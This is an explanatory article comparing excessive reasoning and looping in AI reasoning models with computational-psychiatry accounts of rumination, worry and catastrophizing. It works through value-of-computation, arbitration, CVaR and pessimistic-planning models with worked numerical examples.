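# Excessive planning in AI reasoning models and the computational psychiatry of rumination and worry

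## Planning, its cost and when to stop

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers a question or takes an action. This text, called the reasoning trace, can run from a few lines to many thousands of words, and on hard problems in mathematics or programming the extra text often leads to a better answer. The first widely used reasoning models were released in 2024. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, where each new input depends on what its earlier actions did. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again.

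Long reasoning can also go wrong. *Overthinking* means continuing to reason after it has stopped being useful. It is verbose if it only wastes computation, and harmful if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. A *loop* is a reasoning trace that keeps returning to the same text or idea without progress. *Catastrophizing*, a clinical term, means giving the worst possible outcomes too much weight when simulating the future. For example, an agent would be catastrophizing if it took one routine error message as a sign that its whole project had failed.

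People also do things that look similar to excessive planning in AI models. They go over an old quarrel again and again, or lie awake working out how a cough could turn out to be fatal. Psychiatrists and neuroscientists have tried to explain such states as faults in the computations behind decisions. Their explanations rest on the problem of deciding when more thought is worthwhile, which any thinker faces, whether a person, a rat or a program.

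### Rumination, worry and catastrophizing

Clinicians group rumination and worry together as repetitive negative thinking. *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* (Stenzel, Keller and colleagues, 2025) defines this as thinking that is repetitive, passive or hard to control, and focused on negative content. It occurs in many disorders, and it raises the risk that a disorder will begin, persist or return after treatment.

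Rumination is repetitive thought about past losses, distress and their causes that does not lead to a solution. The usual definition comes from the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema, who described it as a response to low mood in which people dwell passively on their symptoms and what those symptoms might mean. According to the review *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing* (2020), people who ruminate stay fixed on their problems without acting on them, and the habit makes it harder for them to think of alternatives or turn their attention elsewhere.

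Worry is repetitive, hard-to-control thought about possible future harm. Thomas Borkovec, whose definition most researchers use, called it an attempt to solve a problem mentally when the outcome is uncertain and might be bad. Worry on this definition is a kind of planning, so it is easier than rumination to compare with what a reasoning model does. The review *Does Repetitive Negative Thinking Influence Alcohol Use?* (2019) finds that the two differ mainly in content and time orientation, with rumination focused on past losses and worry on future threats.

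Researchers disagree about how separate worry and rumination are. *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing* treats them as distinct. Stenzel and colleagues point to questionnaire studies in which a single common factor underlies both, and Yang (2026), in *Repetitive negative thinking as a transdiagnostic bridge between childhood trauma and depression*, cites a brain-imaging study in which they produced overlapping patterns of activity. Some evidence also suggests that the form of the thinking does more damage than its subject. In an earlier meta-analysis of young people that Stenzel and colleagues summarize, treatments aimed at the process of repetitive thinking reduced it by 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for treatments aimed at the content of the negative thoughts. This is encouraging for a comparison with machines, because researchers can look for a repetitive process in a reasoning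 trace without settling whether the machine feels anything bad.

In the clinical literature, catastrophizing can mean overestimating how likely a disaster is, or overestimating how bad an event would be if it happened, as when a snub at a party seems unbearable. Pike, Serfaty and Robinson (2021) distinguish these two facets in *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire* and trace the term to the psychotherapists Albert Ellis and Aaron Beck. The two usually occur together. Because expected loss is probability multiplied by severity, someone who overestimates both by a factor of five will act as if the expected loss were twenty-five times its true size.

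Catastrophizing overlaps with worry but is distinct from it. In the analyses by Pike and colleagues, the items on catastrophizing grouped separately from those on anxiety and worry. Researchers have also measured catastrophizing with an interview in which a person starts from one concern, keeps adding the next bad thing that could follow, and rates how likely each step is. Worriers produce longer chains than other people, with more disastrous steps.

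### Computational psychiatry and its extension to computers

Computational psychiatry models the brain's computations and looks for where they could fail. Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015), in *Computational Psychiatry*, present the field partly as an answer to a weakness in the standard diagnostic manuals, which define each disorder by its symptoms without giving a mechanism that would produce them. Researchers build an explicit model of how a person forms beliefs and makes choices, change one quantity in it, and check whether the simulated behaviour comes to resemble that of patients. An *account* of a symptom is a theory precise enough to predict experimental results in this way.

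One of their examples shows how orderly reasoning can end in an odd belief. An experimenter hides two jars of beads, one 85% green and the other 85% red, and draws 25 beads in view of an observer. The colours come in long runs with a few strays, and an observer who knows the true proportions would conclude that someone had swapped the jars twice. If the experimenter has instead told the observer that each jar is 99.9% one colour, every stray bead looks like evidence of another swap, and the observer counts eight swaps. The observer's inference is sound, but it relies on a false assumption about the jars.

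*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys et al., 2015) sorts such failures into three classes, according to whether the trouble lies in how a person frames the task, in the mechanisms they use to solve it, or in the experience their environment has given them. *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) applies the same scheme to machines, describing the classes as solving the wrong problem, reaching the wrong solution, and being adapted to the wrong environment.

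A decision-maker solves the wrong problem when its objective leads to harm even if pursued flawlessly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole Earth into them. Anxiety is a human example. A person bent on avoiding every catastrophe may seem unreasonably cautious to others, yet be acting correctly given that aim.

In adaptation to the wrong environment, habits or expectations formed in one setting persist in another where they no longer help. In one experiment, a cup of food moved away from chicks at twice their speed when they approached it and towards them when they walked away. The chicks kept approaching. Schulz and Dayan emphasise cases where the old habit prevents the experience that would correct it. Children who have learned that promised rewards often don't arrive tend to take what is available now, so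 they may never discover that a new home is more reliable than the old one.

A decision-maker with the right objective and expectations can still reach the wrong solution. Calculating the exact state of the world and the long-run result of every possible action takes more computation than any brain or computer can do, so every real decision-maker uses shortcuts, and each shortcut fails in some situations.

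Computers are included because, if the failures come from the difficulty of the decisions, a machine that faces similar decisions with limited resources should fail in similar ways. In one example, which resembles anxious withdrawal, some control algorithms reduce their actions when uncertainty is high. This is a sensible precaution, but it can stop them from acting at all, and so from learning that it is safe to act. Schulz and Dayan also list ways in which machines differ from people. Machines do not tire or get bored, and they have far more memory and speed, but they lack most of the social sense that would stop a person from making paperclips at the expense of everything else.

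The article is a proposal with no experiment, published several years before reasoning models appeared. The machines it discusses are image classifiers, trading programs and a chatbot. The authors considered only bad decisions and "pragmatically, if pusillanimously, punt" on emotions, because scientists still dispute the status of emotions even in animals. This is a large omission for a comparison with rumination and worry, since clinicians define both partly by their distressing content. The comparison is therefore limited to the process of thinking: when it starts, which possibilities it covers, and what ends it.

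### Two ways to choose

Planning means simulating the consequences of possible actions in order to choose among them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward, call this *model-based control* because it requires a model of how the world responds to actions. The alternative is *model-free control*, in which the agent chooses using stored values learned from past rewards, without simulating anything.

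Adams and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rat that has learned to find salty food in a maze. A model-based rat knows the layout of the maze and where each kind of food is, while a model-free rat knows only that a certain sequence of left and right turns has led to food. If the experimenter blocks the usual path, or if the rat is thirsty and should avoid salty food, the model-based rat can use its knowledge of the maze to choose another route, but the model-free rat's stored sequence doesn't help.

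Model-free learning works by correcting errors of prediction. Let $V(s)$ be the stored value of situation $s$, $r$ the reward that arrives there and $s'$ the situation that follows. The prediction error is

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

and the learner adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it to the stored value, so that $V(s)$ becomes $V(s)+\varepsilon\delta$. The arithmetic is trivial, which is the attraction. The price is slowness. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a place worth 0.5 that suddenly yields nothing, and leads to nothing, still has a stored value of 0.45 after one disappointing visit and about 0.41 after two. Model-based control can react at once to such news, but its calculations grow quickly. Three options at each of ten steps already make 59,049 sequences to consider.

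The two methods can also exchange information. In Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1991, the agent draws imagined experiences from its model of the world and uses them to train its stored values, much as if they had happened. Schulz and Dayan report, in half a sentence and without developing the idea, speculation that such exchanges play a part in conditions that involve rumination. If an agent learns from imagined events as it does from real ones, repeatedly going over a bad outcome could lower the stored value of everything connected with it. Later theories of particular symptoms have worked out similar ideas in detail.

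### Arbitration between planning and habit

An agent with two ways to choose must decide which one to use for a given choice. Researchers call this decision *arbitration*. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed the most influential theory of it in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, to explain a puzzling set of results with rats.

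In the basic experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing, either by feeding the rat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness, and tests whether the rat still presses the lever when pressing no longer delivers food. A rat that plans should stop, since it can foresee an outcome it no longer wants, while a rat that relies on stored values should continue, because the value attached to the lever contains no record of which food it leads to. Rats with moderate training press much less, but after extensive training they press as before, which psychologists call a habit.

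The theory has to account for two cases in which the rat's behaviour stays sensitive to the spoiled food even after long training. One is when the rat can perform two different actions for two different foods. The other seems to be entering the tray, the action closest to the reward, although the evidence there is thinner. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, never form the habit, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex removes the sensitivity even after only moderate training. This suggests that either system can control behaviour on its own.

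Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates an action's value both by planning and from stored values, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and uses the less uncertain one. Planning makes efficient use of experience, because one new fact immediately alters every prediction that depends on it, but each step of the search adds some error. Stored values avoid this error but take a lot of experience to become accurate. Planning is therefore more reliable early in training, while stored values later become more reliable for actions several steps from the reward. When a rat's experience is split between two actions and two foods, each stored value is based on less data, and planning remains more reliable.

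Their simulations reproduced the pattern in the rats, but only qualitatively, and the simulated takeover by habit depends on the assumption that error accumulates with each step of search. Under this theory, relying on habit can be rational, because both systems seek the same rewards and a well-functioning brain hands control to habit exactly when habit is the better guide.

Planning takes time, so uncertainty alone doesn't determine when it is worthwhile. Rats in a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and turn their heads from one arm to the other, as if trying out each choice. They do this less as they learn the maze. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) proposes a theory that treats the time spent pausing as a loss. In the model, the habit system stores a distribution of possible values for each action.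 The animal can use these distributions alone to estimate how much it would gain by learning an action's true value.

Knowledge of that kind helps only if it changes the choice. Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest stored value and $a_2$ the runner-up. In the notation of *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* (2013), the gain from learning that action $a$ is really worth $x$ is

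$$G_a(x)=\begin{cases}Q(a_2)-x & \text{if } a=a_1 \text{ and } x<Q(a_2)\\ x-Q(a_1) & \text{if } a\neq a_1 \text{ and } x>Q(a_1)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Q$ is the average stored value. The value of perfect information, $\text{VPI}(a)$, is the average of this gain over all the values that $x$ might take. Against it stands the reward that the animal forgoes while it thinks, which is its average rate of reward $\bar{R}$ multiplied by the time $\tau$ that planning takes. The animal should plan when

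$$\text{VPI}(a) > \bar{R}\,\tau.$$

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the favourite action is worth 0.6 and the alternative is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7. Thinking about the alternative has an even chance of revealing an improvement of 0.1, so the value of perfect information is 0.05. An animal that normally gains 0.02 a second should spend two seconds on the question, giving up 0.04, but not three, which would mean giving up 0.06.

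The rule of Keramati and colleagues explains the same results as the earlier theory and some others. Training reduces the uncertainty in stored values until nothing the animal could plausibly discover by planning would change its choice, and it then stops planning. When two options are equally good, their values never separate enough for this to happen, so the animal keeps planning. The rule also implies that an animal in rich surroundings should think less, because it loses more reward with every second of delay, and that an animal with little to gain elsewhere can deliberate at length. The rule's weakest point is its assumption that planning reveals an option's true value. When that is false, as it may be just after the rewards have switched places, the animal will sometimes spend time on planning that cannot provide the benefit the rule assumes.

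Tests on people give arbitration some support but also complicate it. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) reports that participants planned more as the task became more complex, but fell back on model-free choice when it was both complex and highly uncertain. Planning can also be partial. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe people and machines as simulating a few steps ahead and then relying on a habitual value for later steps.

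How the brain arbitrates between model-based and model-free control is not settled. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) said that arbitration needed much more work. In *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, Lei and Solway (2022) still found it unclear how the two systems interact while a person deliberates. Researchers nonetheless use uncertainty-based arbitration to model patients, including people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024).

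### The value of one more step of thought

Arbitration covers the choice between planning and habit. A thinker must also decide what to think about and when to stop. The whole process of starting, directing and stopping thinking is called *meta-control*. Its central quantity comes from artificial intelligence research on game-playing programs. Between 1988 and 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of a program's calculation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks.

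Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, state the idea in modern notation. Let $b$ stand for the thinker's present beliefs, and let $U(b)$ be the expected worth of the best choice available on those beliefs. A computation $c$ changes the beliefs to $b'$, in a way that the thinker cannot know beforehand. The value of computation, for a single step, is

$$\text{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[U(b')\big]-U(b)-\text{cost}(c).$$

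The value of one more step of thought is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the cost of that step. The thinker should take the step with the highest value and stop when no step has a positive value. If a step would leave the same action ranked first whatever its result, it cannot improve the choice, so its value is negative after subtracting its cost.

Russell and Wefald's full definition of a computation's value counts the improvement from that computation and from everything the thinker would sensibly go on to compute afterwards, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The one-step version gives the same answer when each computation brings less improvement than the one before it. Otherwise, a thinker using the one-step version stops too soon. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an official who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation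 may be too noisy to justify leaving people where they are, but two or three together could.

Callaway and colleagues also measured how much reward the one-step rule loses in a small task. A program had to predict which of two outcomes was more likely, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. It could first collect up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence, with a deduction from its reward for each. After one piece, the evidence favors one outcome by one to nil. A second piece can at most tie the count, which would not help the program choose, so the one-step rule assigns that piece no value and stops. Where the best policy called for more than one piece, a rule trained to look further ahead earned between 7% and 36% more, depending on the size of the deduction.

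Computing the full value exactly is usually impractical, because deciding how to think would take more thought than the original problem. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people avoid this problem by learning from experience which kinds of thinking are worthwhile, and that this learning is at least sometimes model-free. If that is right, a person's sense of when to stop thinking is a habit, and like other habits it can be wrong, for instance because the person learned it in a setting they have since left.

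There are limits on how long sensible thinking can last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that if every computation costs $c$, the expected number $N$ of computations under the best policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\;\le\;\frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big]-\max_i \mu_i\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is the true worth of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its present estimate. The bracket is the value of perfect information again, so on average a rational thinker never spends more on thought than certainty would be worth. The best policy also stops with probability one.

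Optimal deliberation has no fixed maximum length, however. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 1/2 and a risky one whose chance of success is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Each simulation of the risky option yields a success or a failure, and only the difference between the two tallies matters. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy continues until one tally leads by two. Because the tallies can keep drawing level, deliberation can be arbitrarily long, though the probability of this falls exponentially with length. A long reasoning trace therefore does not prove a fault, since one would also have to know what the later steps could still have changed.

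### An illustration: checking an answer

An invented example shows how different faults lead to different kinds of excess. A thinker has an answer that is worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and believes there is a 10% chance that it contains an error. Each check subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. If there is an error, a check finds it 80% of the time, and the thinker then corrects it. A check never flags an error in a correct answer.

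The first check has a 10% × 80% chance of rescuing the answer, so it is worth 0.08 before its cost, and the thinker should make it. Suppose it finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, a believed chance of error $p$ falls after a clean check to

$$p'=\frac{0.2\,p}{1-0.8\,p},$$

which takes 10% down to about 2.2%. A second check would be worth 0.8 × 0.022, or about 0.017. That is less than 0.02, and thinking should stop. Every later check is worth less still, so the one-step rule is safe to use here.

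| Check | Believed chance of error beforehand | Expected gain | Worth making at a cost of 0.02? | At a cost of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.080 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.017 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.44% | 0.0035 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.0007 | no | no |

If the thinker treats the cost of each check as 0.001 when it is really 0.02, it makes three checks if nothing turns up, and then stops. Its answers are right 99.9% of the time instead of 98%, but the payoff after the true cost of checking drops from 0.96 to about 0.94. This is verbose overthinking, in which a misjudged cost leads to too much checking but the checking still ends.

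A thinker can also check too much because it overestimates how likely or how serious an error is. If the cost stays at 0.02 but the thinker starts out believing that the chance of error is 50%, it again makes three checks. If it correctly believes that the chance is 10% but treats a wrong answer as fifty times as bad as it is, it makes four. These overestimates are the two facets of catastrophizing. An observer who only counted checks could not distinguish either of them from a thinker that simply assigns a low cost to thinking.

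Extra thought can turn a right answer wrong when the thinker gives its result too much weight. Suppose each check also raises a false alarm on 2% of correct answers, and the thinker changes its answer at every alarm. After one clean check, a second would spoil slightly more right answers than it repaired wrong ones, so it would do harm even if checking took no time or effort. A thinker who weighed the second check's alarm properly would keep the answer, because it would still have about a 52% chance of being right.

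A loop requires a different fault, in which the thinker fails to revise its belief after a check finds no error. This can happen even when the cost is correct and the checks are accurate. The estimated chance of error stays at 10%, so every further check still looks worth 0.08. If the answer is right, the thinker checks forever, although each decision to check is correct given what it believes. Raising the cost of thinking does not fix this. Unless the thinker updates its belief, it never stops at any cost below 0.08 and never starts at any cost above 0.08, so no cost produces the single check that the problem calls for.

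## Formal accounts of rumination, worry and catastrophizing

Rumination and worry, like checking an answer too often, could have several different causes, and researchers disagree mainly about which is responsible. Some attribute them to the learned habits that govern thinking, others to the weight a person gives to bad outcomes or to the person's initial beliefs.

### Thinking as a learned behaviour

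*From tripping and falling to ruminating and worrying* (Peter Hitchcock and Michael Frank, 2024) starts from the idea that people learn and control mental actions in much the same way as movements. "Tripping" and "falling" are loose words for failures of motor control, and a fall can have many causes. Hitchcock and Frank propose that "rumination" and "worry" are equally loose words for failures of meta-control.

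One account divides meta-control into four stages, each with different risks. At the first stage, the risk is that the train of thought is open-ended. "How do I get to the station by nine?" breaks into smaller questions and has a recognisable answer, whereas "Why do things always go wrong for me?" has no obvious place to begin and no answer that would settle it. At the second stage, the thinker pursues a subgoal, such as recalling what a colleague said, and people differ in how well they do this. The third stage is switching between subgoals, and someone who switches poorly may stay on one that is finished or hopeless. At the fourth stage, the thinker learns from the result which kinds of thinking to repeat.

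A problem at any stage can lead to the same excess of negative thought, so people who ruminate may do so for different reasons and need different kinds of help. The account will be hard to test until researchers can measure the stages separately, because almost any pattern of rumination fits one of them.

Some evidence suggests that the learning at the fourth stage is hard for most people. In *The Challenge of Learning Adaptive Mental Behavior* (2024), Hitchcock and Frank had participants learn by trial and error whether adding or subtracting two numbers was more likely to pay off when a certain picture was on the screen. In a comparison condition with the same odds, participants chose between typing the letters at the top of the screen and those at the bottom. Across two experiments with 300 people, most learned the mental choice less well than the typing choice. The difference remained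 in a later test without feedback, although some participants showed the opposite pattern. Modelling traced the difficulty to *credit assignment*, which means working out which action led to a result. A person who assigns credit badly could keep up a useless way of thinking for years. For example, someone who worries about every exam and usually passes might believe that worrying helped them pass.

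Learning can also go wrong when thinking is itself rewarded. Hitchcock (2025) showed this with a simulated learner in *Repetitive Negative Thinking Naturally Emerges in a Model that Learns to Gate*. The learner has a working memory, the small store of information held in mind, and learns from reward which items to admit to it. Hitchcock used the items to represent thoughts with emotional content and rewarded the learner for admitting them, whether or not the thoughts were useful.

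The learner still acted sensibly, but its thinking took on the defining features of repetitive negative thinking. It became repetitive because the learner came to admit items selectively. It became negative because the learner kept admitting negative items that fit the current theme and was slow to stop admitting negative distractions. It also became hard to control. After long training, the learner was very likely to choose its most probable strategy, whatever the value of the parameter that normally makes it explore alternatives. Its thinking was less productive when the emotional tone of one sequence of thoughts strongly influenced the next.

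The loss of control is easy to reproduce with a standard rule for choosing between strategies. The rule gives strategy $i$ the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta h_j}},$$

where $h_i$ is the learned preference for that strategy and $\beta$ sets how closely the choice follows the preferences, so that a lower $\beta$ means more exploration. Suppose there are two strategies whose preferences differ by 1. Halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of choosing the favourite from 73% to 62%. If long training has widened the difference to 10, the same change lowers the chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

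Hitchcock's simulation shows that a reward for admitting thoughts is enough to produce the pattern, but it does not show whether people receive such a reward. Relief is one possible source, since most events people worry about do not happen.

### Starting, stopping and framing a plan

More than thirty years ago, the clinical scientist Andrew Mathews proposed that worry evolved to help people plan for danger. He observed that anxious patients planned unproductively, for example by repeatedly imagining that they succumbed to a threat. The psychologist Paul Sharp has turned this idea into a framework based on current models of planning. *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025) focuses on two parts of it, meta-control and *task construal*, which means choosing the events and actions to include when imagining a situation.

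According to Sharp, in *What if your worry problem is really a planning problem?*, chronic worriers may start planning too readily because they overvalue its benefits or undervalue its drawbacks. For example, someone might lie in bed planning for a job interview months away, when it would be far better to sleep and plan later.

Sharp also suggests two reasons why a worrier might never accept a plan as good enough. The worrier may simulate outcomes so catastrophic that no plan seems able to prevent them, or may demand too much of a plan, such as a 95% chance of getting the job.

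These faults can have similar effects. In a made-up example, each plan a person thinks of has a chance of success that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who accepts the first plan above 70% will consider 3.3 plans on average, while someone who insists on 95% will consider 20. Someone who has the 70% standard but imagines every plan to be half as likely to succeed as it is will never stop, because even a perfect plan will seem to have only a 50% chance.

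Task construal, or which details a person includes when thinking about a task, affects how much there is to plan. Most people preparing for an interview think about the likely questions and ignore how they will open the door. A chronic worrier might also simulate how to move and breathe to avoid seeming awkward, leaving less effort for the questions. The burden grows quickly because ten such details with two versions each give 1,024 versions of the scene.

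The choice of details can also restart planning that had finished. Sharp told the Azrieli Foundation's *Cracking the Code of the Anxious Mind* (2026) that people with these tendencies "imagine new totally irrelevant threats when they start planning", and that each new threat gives them a reason to plan again. Let $m$ be the average number of new threats that one round of planning brings to mind, and suppose each threat needs its own round. If $m$ is below 1, a single threat leads to $1/(1-m)$ rounds on average, which is two rounds when $m$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If $m$ is above 1, the planning may never end, even if every round produces a good plan for its threat.

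Sharp's framework identifies places where planning could go wrong, but most of the work of measuring each fault in a given person remains to be done. Asking people about their plans is not enough, because brain recordings suggest that the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, can run through four actions in 150 milliseconds, too fast for awareness. Researchers therefore infer plans from choices in mazes and other tasks whose rules they know completely, or decode them from brain activity. An early result that fits the framework, reported in the review *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, is that people with more severe worry seem to plan around threats even when an experimenter has told them that the threats are irrelevant.

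### Planning by the worst outcomes

A planner that starts and stops thinking at the right times, given its aims, could still seem to worry too much if it judged plans by their worst outcomes. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, describe such a planner with a measure from finance called *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR. It is the average outcome within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

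$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z<q_\alpha(Z)\big].$$

Here $Z$ is the outcome and $q_\alpha(Z)$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes fall. When $\alpha$ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it depends only on the very worst outcome. This definition assumes that outcomes vary continuously. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the general form is

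$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\sup_{\nu}\Big\{\nu-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu-Z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\nu-Z)^+$ is the amount by which $Z$ falls short of $\nu$, or zero if it does not, and $\sup$ means the highest value that any choice of $\nu$ can give.

A plan with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50 has an average outcome of +4. In the worst fifth of cases, half bring the loss and half bring the gain, so the average is −20. The general formula gives the same answer at $\nu=10$, since $10-(0.1\times 60)/0.2=-20$. If doing nothing is worth 0, a planner that goes by the overall average accepts the plan, while one that goes by the average of the worst fifth rejects it and has a reason to keep searching for something safer.

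Suppose that further thought can turn up precautions that make the loss less likely. The value of the plan then changes as follows.

| Chance of losing 50 | Average | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4 | −20 | −50 |
| 5% | +7 | −5 | −50 |
| 2.5% | +8.5 | +2.5 | −20 |
| 1% | +9.4 | +7 | −2 |

Halving the risk from 10% to 5% raises the average outcome by 3 and the average of the worst fifth of outcomes by 15. If finding the precaution takes effort equivalent to 5 in the same units, it is worthwhile only for the planner that judges plans by the worst fifth. That planner will not accept the plan until the chance of loss is below about 3.3%. For a planner that judges plans by the worst twentieth, halving the risk does not change the plan's value, because the loss still fills the whole of the worst 5%. This planner can therefore do useful work on a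 plan without registering any progress.

CVaR alone does not determine whether such a planner will worry or avoid the situation. The planner will do nothing if that is safe and thinking takes a lot of effort. It will keep thinking if it cannot opt out or if thinking seems to take little effort.

A later article, *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022), links CVaR to thinking. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes the article as combining CVaR with a theory of *replay* to connect it to both pathological avoidance and rumination and worry. Replay is the brain's reactivation of past or possible sequences of events while the animal is resting or doing something else. *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (Mattar and Daw) proposes that an agent should replay events in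 order of their usefulness for later decisions.

Replaying an event is useful if it would change what the agent chooses. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, point out the odd consequence that an agent should replay the bad actions it wrongly tends to choose and not the good ones. If the agent also judges its options by their worst outcomes, routes to a rare disaster matter more to its choices, so replaying them becomes more useful by its own standard. On this view, the worrier competently pursues an unusual objective, which counts as solving the wrong problem in the classification that Schulz and Dayan apply to computers.

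In a long sequence of decisions, a planner can apply its caution to the sequence as a whole or again at every step. Gagne and Dayan call these versions *precommitted* and *nested* CVaR. In one of their examples, each of four steps has a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −1. A precommitted planner that considers only the worst tenth of possible totals values the series at about +0.9. A nested planner with the same $\alpha$ values each step at −1 and the series at −4, a total with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme risk aversion could arise from treating a decision as a long series of separate dangers. If so, encouraging a person to consider the whole series at once should make them less cautious.

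Nesting also makes a planner greatly undervalue distant rewards. Suppose a reward of 1 is three steps away, with a 5% chance of losing it at each step. A nested planner with $\alpha=0.1$ considers only the worst 10% of outcomes at each step. Losing the reward accounts for half of those outcomes, so the planner treats the 5% chance as 50%. It values the reward at 0.125, although the average value is 0.86.

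The two versions also take different routes past a danger. In a simulated grid with a lava pit along the bottom edge, the nested planner climbed to the top before crossing. The precommitted planner took more risk at first and then, having survived, kept further from the pit. But in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd found that the nested version was less cautious in a game where each pump of a virtual balloon earns money but may burst the balloon. Anyone testing the account therefore has to work out its predictions separately for each task.

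Some evidence connects CVaR to rumination in particular. In *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, the value of $\alpha$ that best fitted people's choices in a card game correlated with their rumination scores, in an initial study and a replication. Such fits need care, because risk aversion can resemble other traits. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan reanalysed choices from a widely used planning task and found that if a model leaves out risk, risk-averse people can seem to learn slowly and to repeat their choices out of stubbornness.

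### Expecting to choose badly later

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, base their account of anxiety on the principle that a danger is less of a threat now if a person can avoid it later. For example, cars are dangerous to pedestrians, but a person who can rely on themselves to obey traffic signals gains little by staying indoors. Zorowitz et al. propose that anxious people do not believe they will avoid the danger later.

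An ordinary planner works out the value of an action on the assumption that it will choose the best available option at every later step. Zorowitz and colleagues replace this assumption with a mixture of the best and worst options:

$$Q_w(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[w\max_{a'}Q_w(s',a')+(1-w)\min_{a'}Q_w(s',a')\Big].$$

In this formula, $Q_w(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that situation $s'$ follows, and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. The weight $w$ measures the planner's confidence in its later choices. A planner with $w=1$ expects to choose the best option every time, and one with $w=0$ expects to choose the worst. Whatever its weight, the planner always takes the action with the highest value, so a planner with $w<1$ is wrong only in doubting that it will do the same later.

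To see how far a threat spreads, suppose that a loss of 10 lies ahead, that the planner can always choose a safe option worth 0 instead, and that later outcomes count in full ($\gamma=1$). With $w=1$, the threat has no effect on any earlier position. With $w=0.8$, the position next to the danger is worth $0.8\times 0+0.2\times(-10)=-2$. One step further back, the worst option is to move to that position, so the value is $0.2\times(-2)=-0.4$, and a step before that it is −0.08. With $w=0.4$ the corresponding values are −6, −3.6 and −2.16. At $k$ steps from the danger the value is

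$$-10\,(1-w)^k,$$

which shrinks to less than 0.1 in three steps when $w$ is 0.8 but takes ten steps when $w$ is 0.4.

The effect on behaviour can be large. Suppose moving to the position two steps from the danger also brings a reward of 1. With $w=0.8$ the move is worth $1-0.4=0.6$, and the planner takes it. With $w=0.4$ the move is worth $1-3.6=-2.6$, and the planner gives up a reward it could have collected safely, because it gives more weight to the possibility that it will not walk away afterwards.

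Simulations by Zorowitz and colleagues reproduced several features of anxiety. In the balloon game, planners with a lower $w$ stopped pumping and collected their money earlier, as anxious people do. The model also predicts that anxiety has no effect when a predator attacks at once, because there is no later choice to get wrong. Consistent with this, more anxious people in one experiment fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones.

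The model of Zorowitz and colleagues offers a new explanation of *aversive pruning*, the tendency to reject any course of action that begins with a large loss, even when a larger gain would follow. Earlier researchers proposed that people stop simulating a sequence when they reach the loss, so they never consider the gain. In the new model, the planner considers the whole sequence but doubts that it will make the choices needed to recover. Increasing the later gain should therefore make the sequence more attractive to this pessimistic planner, but not to one that stops at the loss.

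The model may also help explain why anxiety persists. As the planner learns, negative value spreads outwards from the danger one step at a time. In some simulations it eventually surrounded the planner, which no longer predicted any reward and stopped acting. Zorowitz and colleagues compare this to the depression that often follows anxiety. Recovery is slow for the same reason. Even after therapy has corrected a person's belief about future choices, their stored fears remain, and correcting those takes many further experiences.

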